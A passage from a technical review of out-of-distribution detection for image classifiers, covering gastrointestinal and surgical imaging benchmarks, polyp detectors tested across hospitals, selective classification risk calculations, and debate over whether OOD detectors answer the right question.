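4. Compute the score and reject the image if it falls below a threshold:

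$$\text{NCDD} = \alpha \sum_{c \neq n} D_c \; - \; \beta D_n$$

A healthy image should lie close to one centroid and far from the rest, which gives it a high score. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow with the logarithm of the feature norm. Each weight also contains a constant, which the researchers tuned on artificial OOD images. They made these images by taking healthy ones, replacing a random rectangle with random values, and adding speckle noise.

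They also tested the score on Gastrovision, a larger collection with 11 healthy classes and 16 others. The table gives FPR@95, here the percentage of abnormal images that the detector accepts as healthy.

| Network | Kvasirv2, MSP | Kvasirv2, NCDD | Gastrovision, MSP | Gastrovision, NCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.06 | 30.86 | 87.20 | 72.60 |
| ViT-Small | 39.74 | 22.94 | 84.36 | 55.63 |
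| DeiT-base | 52.26 | 37.90 | 86.05 | 52.48 |
| MLP-Mixer | 48.54 | 21.92 | 88.12 | 60.50 |

NCDD beats MSP in every row, often by a wide margin, but it still accepts more than half of Gastrovision's abnormal images as healthy.

The measurements also do not fit the idea behind the score very well. Pokhrel and colleagues expected abnormal images to lie about equally far from all centroids. On Kvasirv2 with ResNet-18, the average distance from an abnormal image to its nearest centroid is 0.64, while the distances to the other two add up to 5.36, or 2.68 each. Abnormal images thus lie about four times closer to one healthy class than to the others, though not as close as healthy images, whose average nearest distance is 0.16. The nearest distance alone gives an FPR@95 of 33.50%, subtracting it from the other distances gives 32.42%, and adding the weights gives 30.86%.

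### Altering the image before scoring it

Test-time augmentation leaves the trained network unchanged. It flips a new image horizontally or vertically, slightly changes its colours, or combines these. It then runs the altered image through the network, computes an ordinary detector score such as ViM, and compares that score with the threshold. A flip is meant to leave the features of a healthy landmark almost unchanged but push an unfamiliar image further from the training data.

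With ViT-Small, applying all three alterations reduced ViM's error on Kvasirv2 from 26.34% to 20.30%. With ResNet-18, a vertical flip reduced it from 29.86% to 26.42%. Pokhrel and colleagues tested two networks, six detectors and seven combinations of alterations. FPR@95 fell in 54 of these 84 cases and rose in 30, although they describe the improvement as consistent across detectors. With ViT-Small, a horizontal flip made all six detectors worse. Picking the best alteration from the test results also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new images.

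The *NCDD* paper does not compare NCDD with ViM, but the two studies report identical MSP results for both ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, so they apparently used the same trained networks and their other results can be compared. On ResNet-18, unaltered ViM accepts slightly fewer of the abnormal images than NCDD (29.86% against 30.86%), and its AUROC is 4 points higher. On ViT-Small, NCDD has the lower FPR@95, but ViM has the higher AUROC (93.70% against 91.61%).

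### Is disease the same as unfamiliar input?

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Polyp Segmentation from an Out-of-Distribution Perspective*, also treat polyps as OOD, but pixel by pixel. They trained a network to fill in hidden parts of 12,190 healthy colonoscopy frames, and they count the regions it reconstructs badly in a new frame as possible polyps. They kept blurred and obstructed frames in the training data so that the network would learn to treat them as normal. That makes sense for finding polyps, but a detector that protects a classifier from bad input has to flag those frames.

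Detecting abnormal tissue and detecting out-of-distribution images overlap when a patient has a disease that the training data lacks. A detector trained only on healthy tissue might catch it, but a classifier with a fixed list of diseases can't. Otherwise the two tasks differ. A polyp classifier has been trained on thousands of common polyps, so they are abnormal but not out-of-distribution, whereas harmless stool may be unlike anything in the training data. The tasks also call for different responses, since a doctor should examine a suspicious lesion but only needs to rinse a dirty lens.

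Kvasirv2 can't be used to test whether a detector can tell disease from harmless features such as bubbles, because all five of its OOD classes show disease or its treatment. A detector that flagged every bubble as diseased would score no lower. Two of the OOD classes, with 2,000 images in total, show dyed tissue, which a detector could flag from the dye alone.

Pokhrel and colleagues found that the features of oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, overlap heavily with those of the healthy Z-line, so distance-based detectors often miss it. An image of an inflamed Z-line still contains the landmark that the classifier was trained to recognise, so it would count as in-distribution under the rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues used to audit ImageNet-O.

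A system that scores well at detecting disease may still fail to recognise bad input, so a clinic would have to test the two abilities separately.

### OpenMIBOOD

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detectors on medical classifiers. It tests 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets assembled around three classifiers.

| ID data | The classifier's task | Covariate-shifted ID | Near OOD | Far OOD |
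|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG (stained tissue) | find dividing cells and their lookalikes | other scanners | other tumour types, from people and dogs | cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR (gallbladder surgery) | name the instrument, if there is one | surgical smoke | other instruments and operations | bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3 (brain MRI) | tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing | another scanner, another type of MRI | strokes, tumours, CT scans | hearts and abdomens |

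The grouping doesn't strictly follow the labels. A CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease still has the label "Alzheimer's disease", so it would usually count as a covariate shift, but Gutbrod and colleagues call it near OOD because they expect an MRI classifier to be unreliable on it. They also argue for testing whether a detector can separate covariate-shifted images from ordinary ID images, because medical training sets are often too small to make a classifier robust to these shifts.

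The next table gives AUROC in percent on the near OOD sets.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |

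On ImageNet-1K, detectors based on logits or probabilities tend to do better than those based on features, but the order reverses on these medical sets. MSP is barely better than chance, and Energy is slightly worse. ViM comes closest to working in both settings, with a mean AUROC of 80.74% on the medical sets and 72.08% on ImageNet-1K. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and that their classifiers have fewer classes, which may keep the ID features in tighter groups, but they leave the precise reason open.

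The all-layer Mahalanobis score is less of a solution than it seems, given what it detects. MIDOG comes close to a controlled experiment on this, because some parts of it differ from the ID data mainly in the scanner, and others only in the type of tumour, with the same scanner, laboratory and stain. The table again gives AUROC in percent.

| Main difference from the ID data | Mahalanobis, all layers | ViM | MSP |
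|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (set 1b) | 98.56 | 58.97 | 51.71 |
| Scanner (set 1c) | 99.82 | 60.48 | 55.02 |
| Tumour type (set 5) | 71.50 | 61.97 | 60.16 |
| Tumour type (set 7) | 73.78 | 50.65 | 53.71 |

The score detects images from a new scanner almost perfectly, but it detects unfamiliar tumours much less well. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours. The score could help warn a hospital that its images differ from the training data. But it might also reject every image from a new scanner, including those the classifier reads correctly, while missing many unfamiliar tumours in images from the old scanner.

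It also had an advantage because its method for weighting the layers uses examples of OOD images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* found that such fitted combinations can fail on sets left out of the fitting. On the polyp images, however, the score reached 99.98% even though the researchers tuned the detectors only on near OOD sets.

### When smoke looks more familiar than clear air

Some PhaKIR results are far below chance. MSP has an AUROC of 23.77% on frames with medium smoke, which means it usually scores a smoky frame as more familiar than a clear one. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often away from the instrument and hardly affects the classifier's features, but that would explain an AUROC near 50%, not one this low.

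The split of the videos between training and testing is a likely cause. The classifier trained on clear frames from four operations, and the 427 clear test frames all come from a fifth. The smoky test frames come from all five. The classifier may well be more confident about a smoky frame from an operation it trained on than about a clear frame from a new patient. If so, the test partly measures whether a frame comes from a patient in the training data, and a fair version would take both clear and smoky frames from the same unseen operations.

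The instrument classifier has a class for "no instrument", and it assigns polyp images to that class with more confidence than it has on ID images, so MSP's AUROC on them is only 28.45%. The classifier is right about nearly all of them, since only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument. Basart's worry about "background" classes in ImageNet classifiers applies here. The detector should still flag the polyp images because the camera is in the wrong organ, but the classifier's confidence can't reveal this when its answer is correct.

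The classifier is more clearly overconfident on the instruments that a surgical robot uses on pigs. When it labels one of these as a "grasper", its average confidence is 94.04%, compared with 79.07% for its grasper predictions on in-distribution frames. The features of these unfamiliar tools cluster near the grasper class, which the classifier seems to use as a default for tools that fit no other class.

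### False alarms in real colonoscopy

Many colonoscopy systems draw a box around each suspected polyp while the doctor watches the screen, rather than classifying the whole image. Frequent false boxes are tiring and distracting. *EndoBoost* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) filters them out by treating real polyps as ID and false alarms as OOD. This is the reverse of the gastrointestinal studies above, where polyps were OOD.

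They first trained a polyp detector that reached a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 97.8% on held-out images from their hospital. They then ran it on real colonoscopy videos, and endoscopists checked its alarms. The resulting dataset has 1,300 real polyps and 1,300 false alarms, with 100 false alarms from each of 13 classes, including stool, bubbles, blur, instruments, folds, blood vessels and the opening of the appendix. The set resembles ImageNet-O because a working detector mistook every false alarm for a polyp, but it also labels each mistake by type.

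The filter cuts out the suspicious box and converts it into a feature vector $e$ with a ResNet-50. A normalizing flow, a chain of 32 reversible transformations, then turns $e$ into a vector $z$ that should follow a standard normal distribution if the box contains a polyp. Because every step is reversible, the probability density of the original features follows exactly:

$$\log p(e) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial e} \right|$$

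The last term corrects for how much the transformations stretch or compress the feature space. A box with a low density is unlike the known polyps, so the filter deletes it.

Trained only on real polyps, the filter reached an AUROC of 79.3%, better than the eight other anomaly detectors compared but hardly good enough for clinical use. Adding about 90 false alarms to the training data and fine-tuning the ResNet-50 raised the AUROC to 96.6%, and adding all the available false alarms raised it to 98.2%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples reached 97.2%, so most of the improvement comes from training on false alarms.

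Wang and colleagues also withheld one class of false alarm at a time to imitate an unanticipated problem. The filter's AUROC on the withheld class averaged 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the best ordinary classifier. The harder classes included folds, the appendix opening and the valve between the small and large bowel, all of which endoscopists also find difficult to distinguish from polyps.

At one threshold, the filter removed 49% of the false alarms without losing a polyp. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the threshold using the test results, and one test portion holds only about 260 polyps. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, losing none of 260 independent polyps would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to 1.1% at 95% confidence. The filter also suppressed false alarms in three video clips totalling about an hour, but Wang and colleagues don't report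 how many it removed there or whether it lost any polyps. They were still running clinical trials to test whether it improves examinations.

### Polyp detectors at new hospitals

Even a simple input filter can fail when images come from a different hospital. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026) describes a classifier from Sendai, Japan, that graded lesions with an image-level accuracy of at least 98.3%. Its developers used fixed limits on pixel brightness to exclude glare, darkness and blur. When they applied the same limits to images from a hospital in Hirosaki, the filter systematically removed patches that clearly showed lesions. The filter was in effect a crude OOD detector, and it rejected usable patches because of covariate shift.

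Using data from several hospitals doesn't automatically test for such failures. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) explains that pooling images from all centres and splitting them at random does not test a model at a new centre. *Endo-DET* (2026) instead used PolypGen, a collection from six hospitals, training on four, tuning on the fifth and testing on the sixth. Its mean average precision, which rewards finding polyps with few false boxes, was 46.0%, compared with 80.4% on the polyp set Kvasir-SEG. The new design improved the PolypGen result by only 3.2 points, far less than the 34.4-point gap between the datasets, although some of that gap may reflect harder images.

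Errors also differ between hospitals. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) broke down the results of programs that outline polyps by centre and found much lower scores at two centres than at the others. The programs often outlined folds as long polyps and missed real polyps that looked like folds.

Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison in *TRUE-Colon*. They trained detectors on SUN, a set of selected video clips, or on REAL-Colon, which contains 60 complete, unedited examinations from several institutions. For two of the detectors, the table gives the percentage of polyp frames in which each found a polyp, with thresholds that allow false alarms on about 4% to 5% of polyp-free frames.

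| Training data | Test data | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | SUN | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| SUN | REAL-Colon | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| REAL-Colon | REAL-Colon | 57.3 | 65.1 |
| REAL-Colon | SUN | 76.5 | 72.8 |

Sensitivity drops sharply when a detector trained on selected clips is tested on full examinations, but not in the other direction. Doerrich and colleagues attribute this to the long polyp-free stretches, blur and instruments that selected clips leave out. Other causes may contribute, since REAL-Colon has about 18 times as many training frames as SUN, and its training and test videos come from the same institutions. Testing a SUN-trained detector on REAL-Colon therefore introduces both new hospitals and unedited video, and the table can't separate their effects.

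The detectors trained on REAL-Colon found all 21 test lesions in at least one frame, which matters more to a patient than the share of frames in which each lesion was found. But false alarms are still a burden. The 12 test videos average about 40,800 polyp-free frames, so a false-alarm rate of 4.3% means roughly 1,750 frames with false boxes per examination, or nearly a minute of video at 30 frames per second.

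*woma* (2026), a model built for endoscopy, does much better. It found 1,293 of 1,347 polyps (96%) in PolypGen images from six hospitals. On 15 complete REAL-Colon videos, it found all 19 polyps with 1.6 false alarms per examination, and 17 of them with 0.2. These tests count only alarms that last at least two seconds. With only 19 polyps, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 83%. The model was worse at naming the type of polyp. Its average recall across types was 63.5%, well short of the developers' target of 80%, and their training data included only 256 frames of serrated lesions. Finding polyps at several hospitals now seems achievable, but recognising rarer types is harder.

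Training can also make a classifier less affected by equipment settings. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori* (2026) describes a polyp-diagnosis system that its developers retrained on images with varied enhancement settings. After retraining, the system's sensitivity varied by only 2% between settings and its specificity by 8%.

### What an ImageNet classifier could reveal about these risks

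The same detector can give opposite results on bowel images when paired with different classifiers. The next table compares AUROC (in percent) between the ImageNet-200 classifiers of Xia and Bouganis (correct-only count) and the surgical-instrument classifier in *OpenMIBOOD*.

| Detector | Colonoscopy frames, ImageNet-200 classifier | Polyp images, instrument classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.75 | 28.45 |
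| Energy | 97.51 | 27.36 |
| ViM | 94.42 | 50.04 |
| Residual | 38.09 | 48.33 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 41.02 | 40.20 |

The images and network designs also differ, so the comparison isn't controlled. But Energy's success on colonoscopy frames can't be due to Energy alone, because with the instrument classifier it did worse than random scores would have.

Testing a detector with an ImageNet classifier covers one real situation, someone sending a medical picture to a system meant for everyday photographs. It can also expose a weakness in the detector's formula. Residual failed on the colonoscopy frames and is no better than chance on the polyp images, so developers of a medical system have reason to check for the same fault in their own network.

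The score doesn't measure how a medical system would handle a new endoscope, because the test has no familiar medical images to compare with the new ones. It also doesn't measure whether a detector can pick out blur, stool or rare lesions, because every frame counts as OOD, clear or obscured, with a rare lesion or a common one. A classifier trained to recognise the lesions in those 12,312 frames should accept, not reject, every frame that shows one clearly.

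## From a benchmark score to risk in use

FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts. The number of wrong answers a system gives also depends on how often OOD images arrive and how often the classifier is wrong about familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis include both in a task they call selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data.

### Selective classification with OOD data

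A selective classifier may decline to answer. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of its inputs are ID and the rest are OOD. The penalty for accepting an image is 0 if it is ID and the answer is right, $\beta$ if it is ID and the answer is wrong, and $1-\beta$ if it is OOD. Only the relative size of the penalties matters, so a single number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 can set both. With $\beta = 0.5$, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and with $\beta = 0.1$, accepting an OOD image is nine times as bad as a wrong answer on an ID image.

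The risk is the average cost of the accepted images. If $N$ stands for the number of accepted images of each kind,

$$R = \frac{\beta\,N_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\beta)\,N_{\text{OOD}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{OOD}}}$$

As in the correct-only count, rejecting an ID image that the classifier would have misclassified does no harm, because the user loses only a wrong answer. A detector for this task therefore doesn't need to distinguish misclassified ID images from OOD images.

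### How a better OOD detector can make the system worse

A detector that perfectly separates in-distribution (ID) images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones accepts every ID image, including the 19% that the ResNet-50 networks misclassify, so 19% of the system's answers are still wrong. A detector that misses some OOD images but also rejects ID images the classifier is unsure about can easily leave the system with a lower error rate.

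Energy beats MSP on average at separating OOD from ID images, but it is worse at separating wrong from correct ID answers, with an AUROC of 82.05% against 90.41% for MSP. On the second task, ViM reaches 80.62%, GradNorm 60.17%, and Residual 47.59%, which is slightly worse than chance. Xia and Bouganis expected this pattern because training fits the softmax to the probability of each label, so a score that differs from the softmax loses some of the information about whether the label is right.

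The better detector then depends on how common OOD images are. Each detector makes fewer mistakes than MSP when the share of OOD images among all inputs is above the value in the table. These values are calculated from Xia and Bouganis's average error rates on each group of test sets. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and uses thresholds that keep 95% of correct answers.

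| Detector | Close sets | Far sets | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | never | 14% | 30% |
| GradNorm | never | 30% | never |
| ViM | never | 18% | 49% |
| SIRC (entropy with Residual) | 7% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

If one image in a hundred is OOD, MSP beats all four detectors in every column. Xia and Bouganis got consistent results when they varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$. MSP was best when mistakes on ID images dominated the risk, and the others improved relative to it as OOD images became more common or mistakes on them counted for more. Energy and ViM clearly overtook MSP on the far sets but did worse than MSP on the close sets at every setting.

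### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to catch more OOD images while keeping the softmax's ability to detect wrong answers. It ranks images by the classifier's uncertainty, $S_1^{\max} - S_1$, multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 for ordinary features and grows exponentially as the feature score $S_2$ falls. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. If its $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, the factor is 2, and the image ranks with images that have ordinary features and an MSP of about 0.81. If its $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21, and the image ranks below every image with ordinary features.

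Adding Residual to softmax entropy reduces the average FPR@95 over the nine sets from 38.24% to 30.05%, but Noise and Textures account for 84% of the improvement. On the other seven sets, the average falls by only 1.7 points. Adding Residual also makes the detector slightly worse at spotting wrong answers, lowering AUROC by less than 0.2 points. The version built on MSP is the safest choice when OOD images are rare, because it accepts almost the same share of wrong answers as MSP alone (52.10% against 52.13%).

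SIRC is not the best possible rule, however. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, and Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived what an ideal system would do if it knew all the probabilities. It would reject an image $x$ when

$$r(x) + \kappa\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} > t$$

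Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the answer would be wrong if the image were ID. The fraction compares how likely the image is among OOD images with how likely it is among ID images, and $\kappa$ grows with the penalty for accepting an OOD image.

SIRC resembles this rule. If $S_2$ follows a normal distribution for both ID and OOD images, with the same spread but a lower mean for OOD images, the ratio of the two probabilities is an exponential function of $S_2$, as in SIRC. But SIRC multiplies the exponential by the classifier's doubt, whereas the ideal rule adds the two terms. When an image's MSP is exactly 1, the doubt is zero, so SIRC gives the image the best possible score however strange its features are. Franc and colleagues nevertheless confirm that SIRC performs very well in practice, where the ideal probabilities are unknown.

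Its advantage may not extend to newer networks. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K on a mix of ID and OOD images and counted both kinds of mistake. The table gives the percentage of accepted images that were mistakes, averaged over thresholds.

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| SIRC (MSP with Residual) | 24.5 | 10.3 |
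| ViM | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| Energy | 35.6 | 21.4 |

One proposal is to keep two scores with separate thresholds and require an image to pass both. Using MSP for wrong answers and ViM for OOD images reduced the figures to 23.2% and 8.2%. The evaluation picks the best pair of thresholds from the test results, so using two scores can never look worse than using one of them alone.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why feature scores often add little to MSP. Much of the information in these scores is about how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which MSP already measures. The useful information that MSP lacks is whether the part of the features outside the main directions looks normal for the predicted class. Their detector measures the distance from that part to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the same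 class. SIRC, by contrast, uses Residual without regard to class.

Combined with MSP, the new score did at least as well as MSP alone in 382 of 385 tests on covariate-shifted images. The gains were smaller where MSP already worked well, falling from 0.42 points of AUROC on one Transformer to 0.08 on another with the same design. These tests measure how well the method detects wrong answers on images from trained classes, so they don't show how well it detects OOD images.

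### A worked example with 100,000 images

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. The classifier is wrong on 19% of the 99,000 ID images, so it gives 80,190 correct answers and 18,810 wrong ones. Each detector's threshold is set to keep 95% of the correct answers, so each rejects about 4,000 of them. The table shows how many mistakes each detector lets through at the rates measured on ResNet-50, depending on whether the 1,000 OOD images resemble Noise or Colonoscopy.

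| Detector | Wrong ID answers accepted | OOD accepted, if like Noise | OOD accepted, if like Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9,806 | 568 | 265 |
| Energy | 13,127 | 291 | 142 |
| ViM | 14,696 | 3 | 446 |
| SIRC (entropy with Residual) | 10,159 | 49 | 181 |

ViM's figures of 3 for Noise and 446 for colonoscopy frames come from the same networks. Anyone who tested ViM only on Noise would underestimate how many colonoscopy frames it accepts by a factor of about 150.

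Wrong ID answers matter far more in this example than accepted OOD images. If the OOD images resemble Noise, ViM catches almost all of them, but the system makes 14,699 mistakes with ViM and 10,374 with MSP. ViM accepts 565 fewer noise images but 4,890 more wrong answers. Its weighted total would be lower than MSP's only if an accepted noise image counted about nine times as much as a wrong answer, which means $\beta$ below about 0.10. If the OOD images resemble Colonoscopy, ViM is worse on both counts, so no weighting favours it over MSP.

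An OOD detector can reject mostly ID images. With Noise as the OOD dataset, ViM rejects about 9,100 images, and only 11% of them are OOD. The rest are ID images, about half of which the classifier labels correctly.

### What has to hold outside the benchmark

The example assumes that someone knows what the OOD images look like and how often they arrive. Xia and Bouganis point out that a system's operators can choose $\beta$ but can't control $\alpha$ and usually know little about it. The operators could check a random sample of inputs by hand, but a rare kind of image may not appear in it. If one input in 10,000 is of that kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

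The threshold must also keep rejecting about the same share of correctly classified images when the images change. If the scores of these images follow a normal distribution and a new camera lowers every score by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to reject 5% of them will reject 12.6%. In the example, the detector would then reject about 10,100 correct answers instead of 4,000. Colonoscopy systems have encountered such shifts between hospitals.

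Thresholds chosen with one kind of OOD image may also work poorly on another. In a smaller experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues set both thresholds using one collection of small photographs as OOD data, then tested them on handwritten digits. The F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers the system keeps with the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 26.0%. Thresholds chosen for the digits would have scored 31.9%. The thresholds chosen with photographs still did better than MSP alone, which scored 24.4%.

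Expected counts can mislead if the inputs are not independent. If the 1,000 OOD images were independent and resembled Colonoscopy, ViM would accept 446 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. If they came from videos of 410 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same video, the standard deviation would be about 225. One mistakenly connected camera could then produce hundreds of accepted frames or hardly any, so the long-run average would be of little help in planning for days with many acceptances.

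The harm from rejecting an image depends on what happens to it next. The risk formula assigns no penalty to rejected images, although someone may have to review them. In the example with Noise, MSP sends about 13,400 images for review, while ViM sends 9,100. If each review takes a minute, the difference is 72 hours of work. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore limit the total share of images that the system may reject, for instance because an expert has to label them. Such a limit could change which detector is best. If nobody reviews the rejected images, the 4,000 correct answers are lost.

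### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Good estimates of all these quantities may not be enough. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for recognising OOD images, however one computes the score. Their argument has five steps.

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data.
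2. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes and has no reason to learn others.
3. Feature scores therefore measure only whether an image looks unusual in those features.
4. Confidence scores measure only whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign.
5. The usual improvements leave this mismatch in place.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

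The third step covers cases where the useful features do exist. On four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the feature directions that best suited a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so someone who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs will arrive can't know which directions to keep.

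The problem in the fourth step occurs even when a classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the trained classes are cat and dog, and the true probabilities for two images, including "something else", are as follows.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Something else | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier has only two labels, so it divides all the probability between them, and image B gets the higher score even though it is almost certainly neither animal. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, MSP can disagree with the best possible rule at every threshold.

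Li and colleagues also give two measured examples. ImageNet photographs that show several trained objects often get low confidence, and confidence-based scores separate them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, the scores are close to chance. This second example is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the striped pictures show zebras, a trained class.

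A series of experiments supports the fifth step. Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers helped on most sets of unfamiliar objects but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A network given an extra "unseen" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines it had been trained to classify. Disagreement between models becomes less useful as in-distribution data grows, because the models can differ less. Larger pretrained models did better but did not eliminate the error.

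Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is under the training data, might seem to answer the right question. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample in which ID points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD points one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data scores each point by its closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of

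$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \left(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2 \approx 85.5\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that places the ID data absurdly far to the left in effect ranks points from left to right and reaches $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 92.1\%$. The worse model is the better detector because it happens to err in the direction away from the OOD data. Detection depends on how the two distributions compare, and a model of one can't supply that.

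### Replies to the argument

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. In one of their examples, increasingly brightening the test images reduces a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the images become OOD, whereas a wrong prediction is much easier to define. A detector that rejected all the slightly brightened images would also discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

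Other researchers have adopted this goal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

The change of goal answers part of the objection to confidence scores. If the aim is to avoid wrong labels, doubt about the label is relevant, and rejecting a confusing ID photograph may be sensible. But the new goal doesn't help with image B, because the classifier still labels it a cat with high confidence, and that label is almost certainly wrong.

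A very low score may also reflect a mistake in the test rather than a limit of the method. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Balachandran describes a detector for document images that had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, on memos labelled as OOD. The model had been trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

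Balachandran's corrected results still largely support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier trained with OOD labels separated the two groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. The model contained the information needed to separate the groups, but finding it required labelled OOD examples.

Large pretrained models can avoid the second step, because training on broad data gives them features that aren't needed to tell cats from dogs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports strong detection from such models without any class labels. With the largest models, a simple Mahalanobis score works about as well as a more elaborate one.

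Fine-tuning on a single kind of image may remove the benefit. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), it can make a pretrained model lose the features that distinguish that kind of image from others. Pretrained models without fine-tuning keep those features but struggle with unfamiliar classes from the same domain, such as a rare lesion among common ones. Scale has not solved the hardest cases among everyday photographs either. At the usual threshold, every ImageNet-trained classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepts most Fi-ImageNet-1k images as in-distribution.

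Franc and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues on the central point and then propose a remedy. They prove that no method can come reliably close to the best rule for every possible mixture of ID and OOD data if it learns from ID data alone. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a general guarantee but leaves room for methods that work on the images a particular system receives. Their remedy is to record unlabelled inputs from the system in use and train a second classifier to tell these from known ID images. Such a classifier estimates

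$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{use}}$ describes the recorded inputs. The result increases with the ratio on the right, which is the quantity the ideal rule needs, so this method does address the question that Li and colleagues want answered.

This method works less well when OOD images are rare. If they make up 1% of inputs, the result for an image ten times as likely among OOD images as among ID images rises only from 1 to 1.09, and detecting that difference takes a lot of data. The recorded OOD images must also resemble future ones. A month of recordings could train a system to recognise a dirty lens, but would help little the first time someone connects the wrong camera. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* found that fitting a detector on more OOD sets narrowed the gap between its results on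 those sets and on a new one, but the available sets were not enough to close it.
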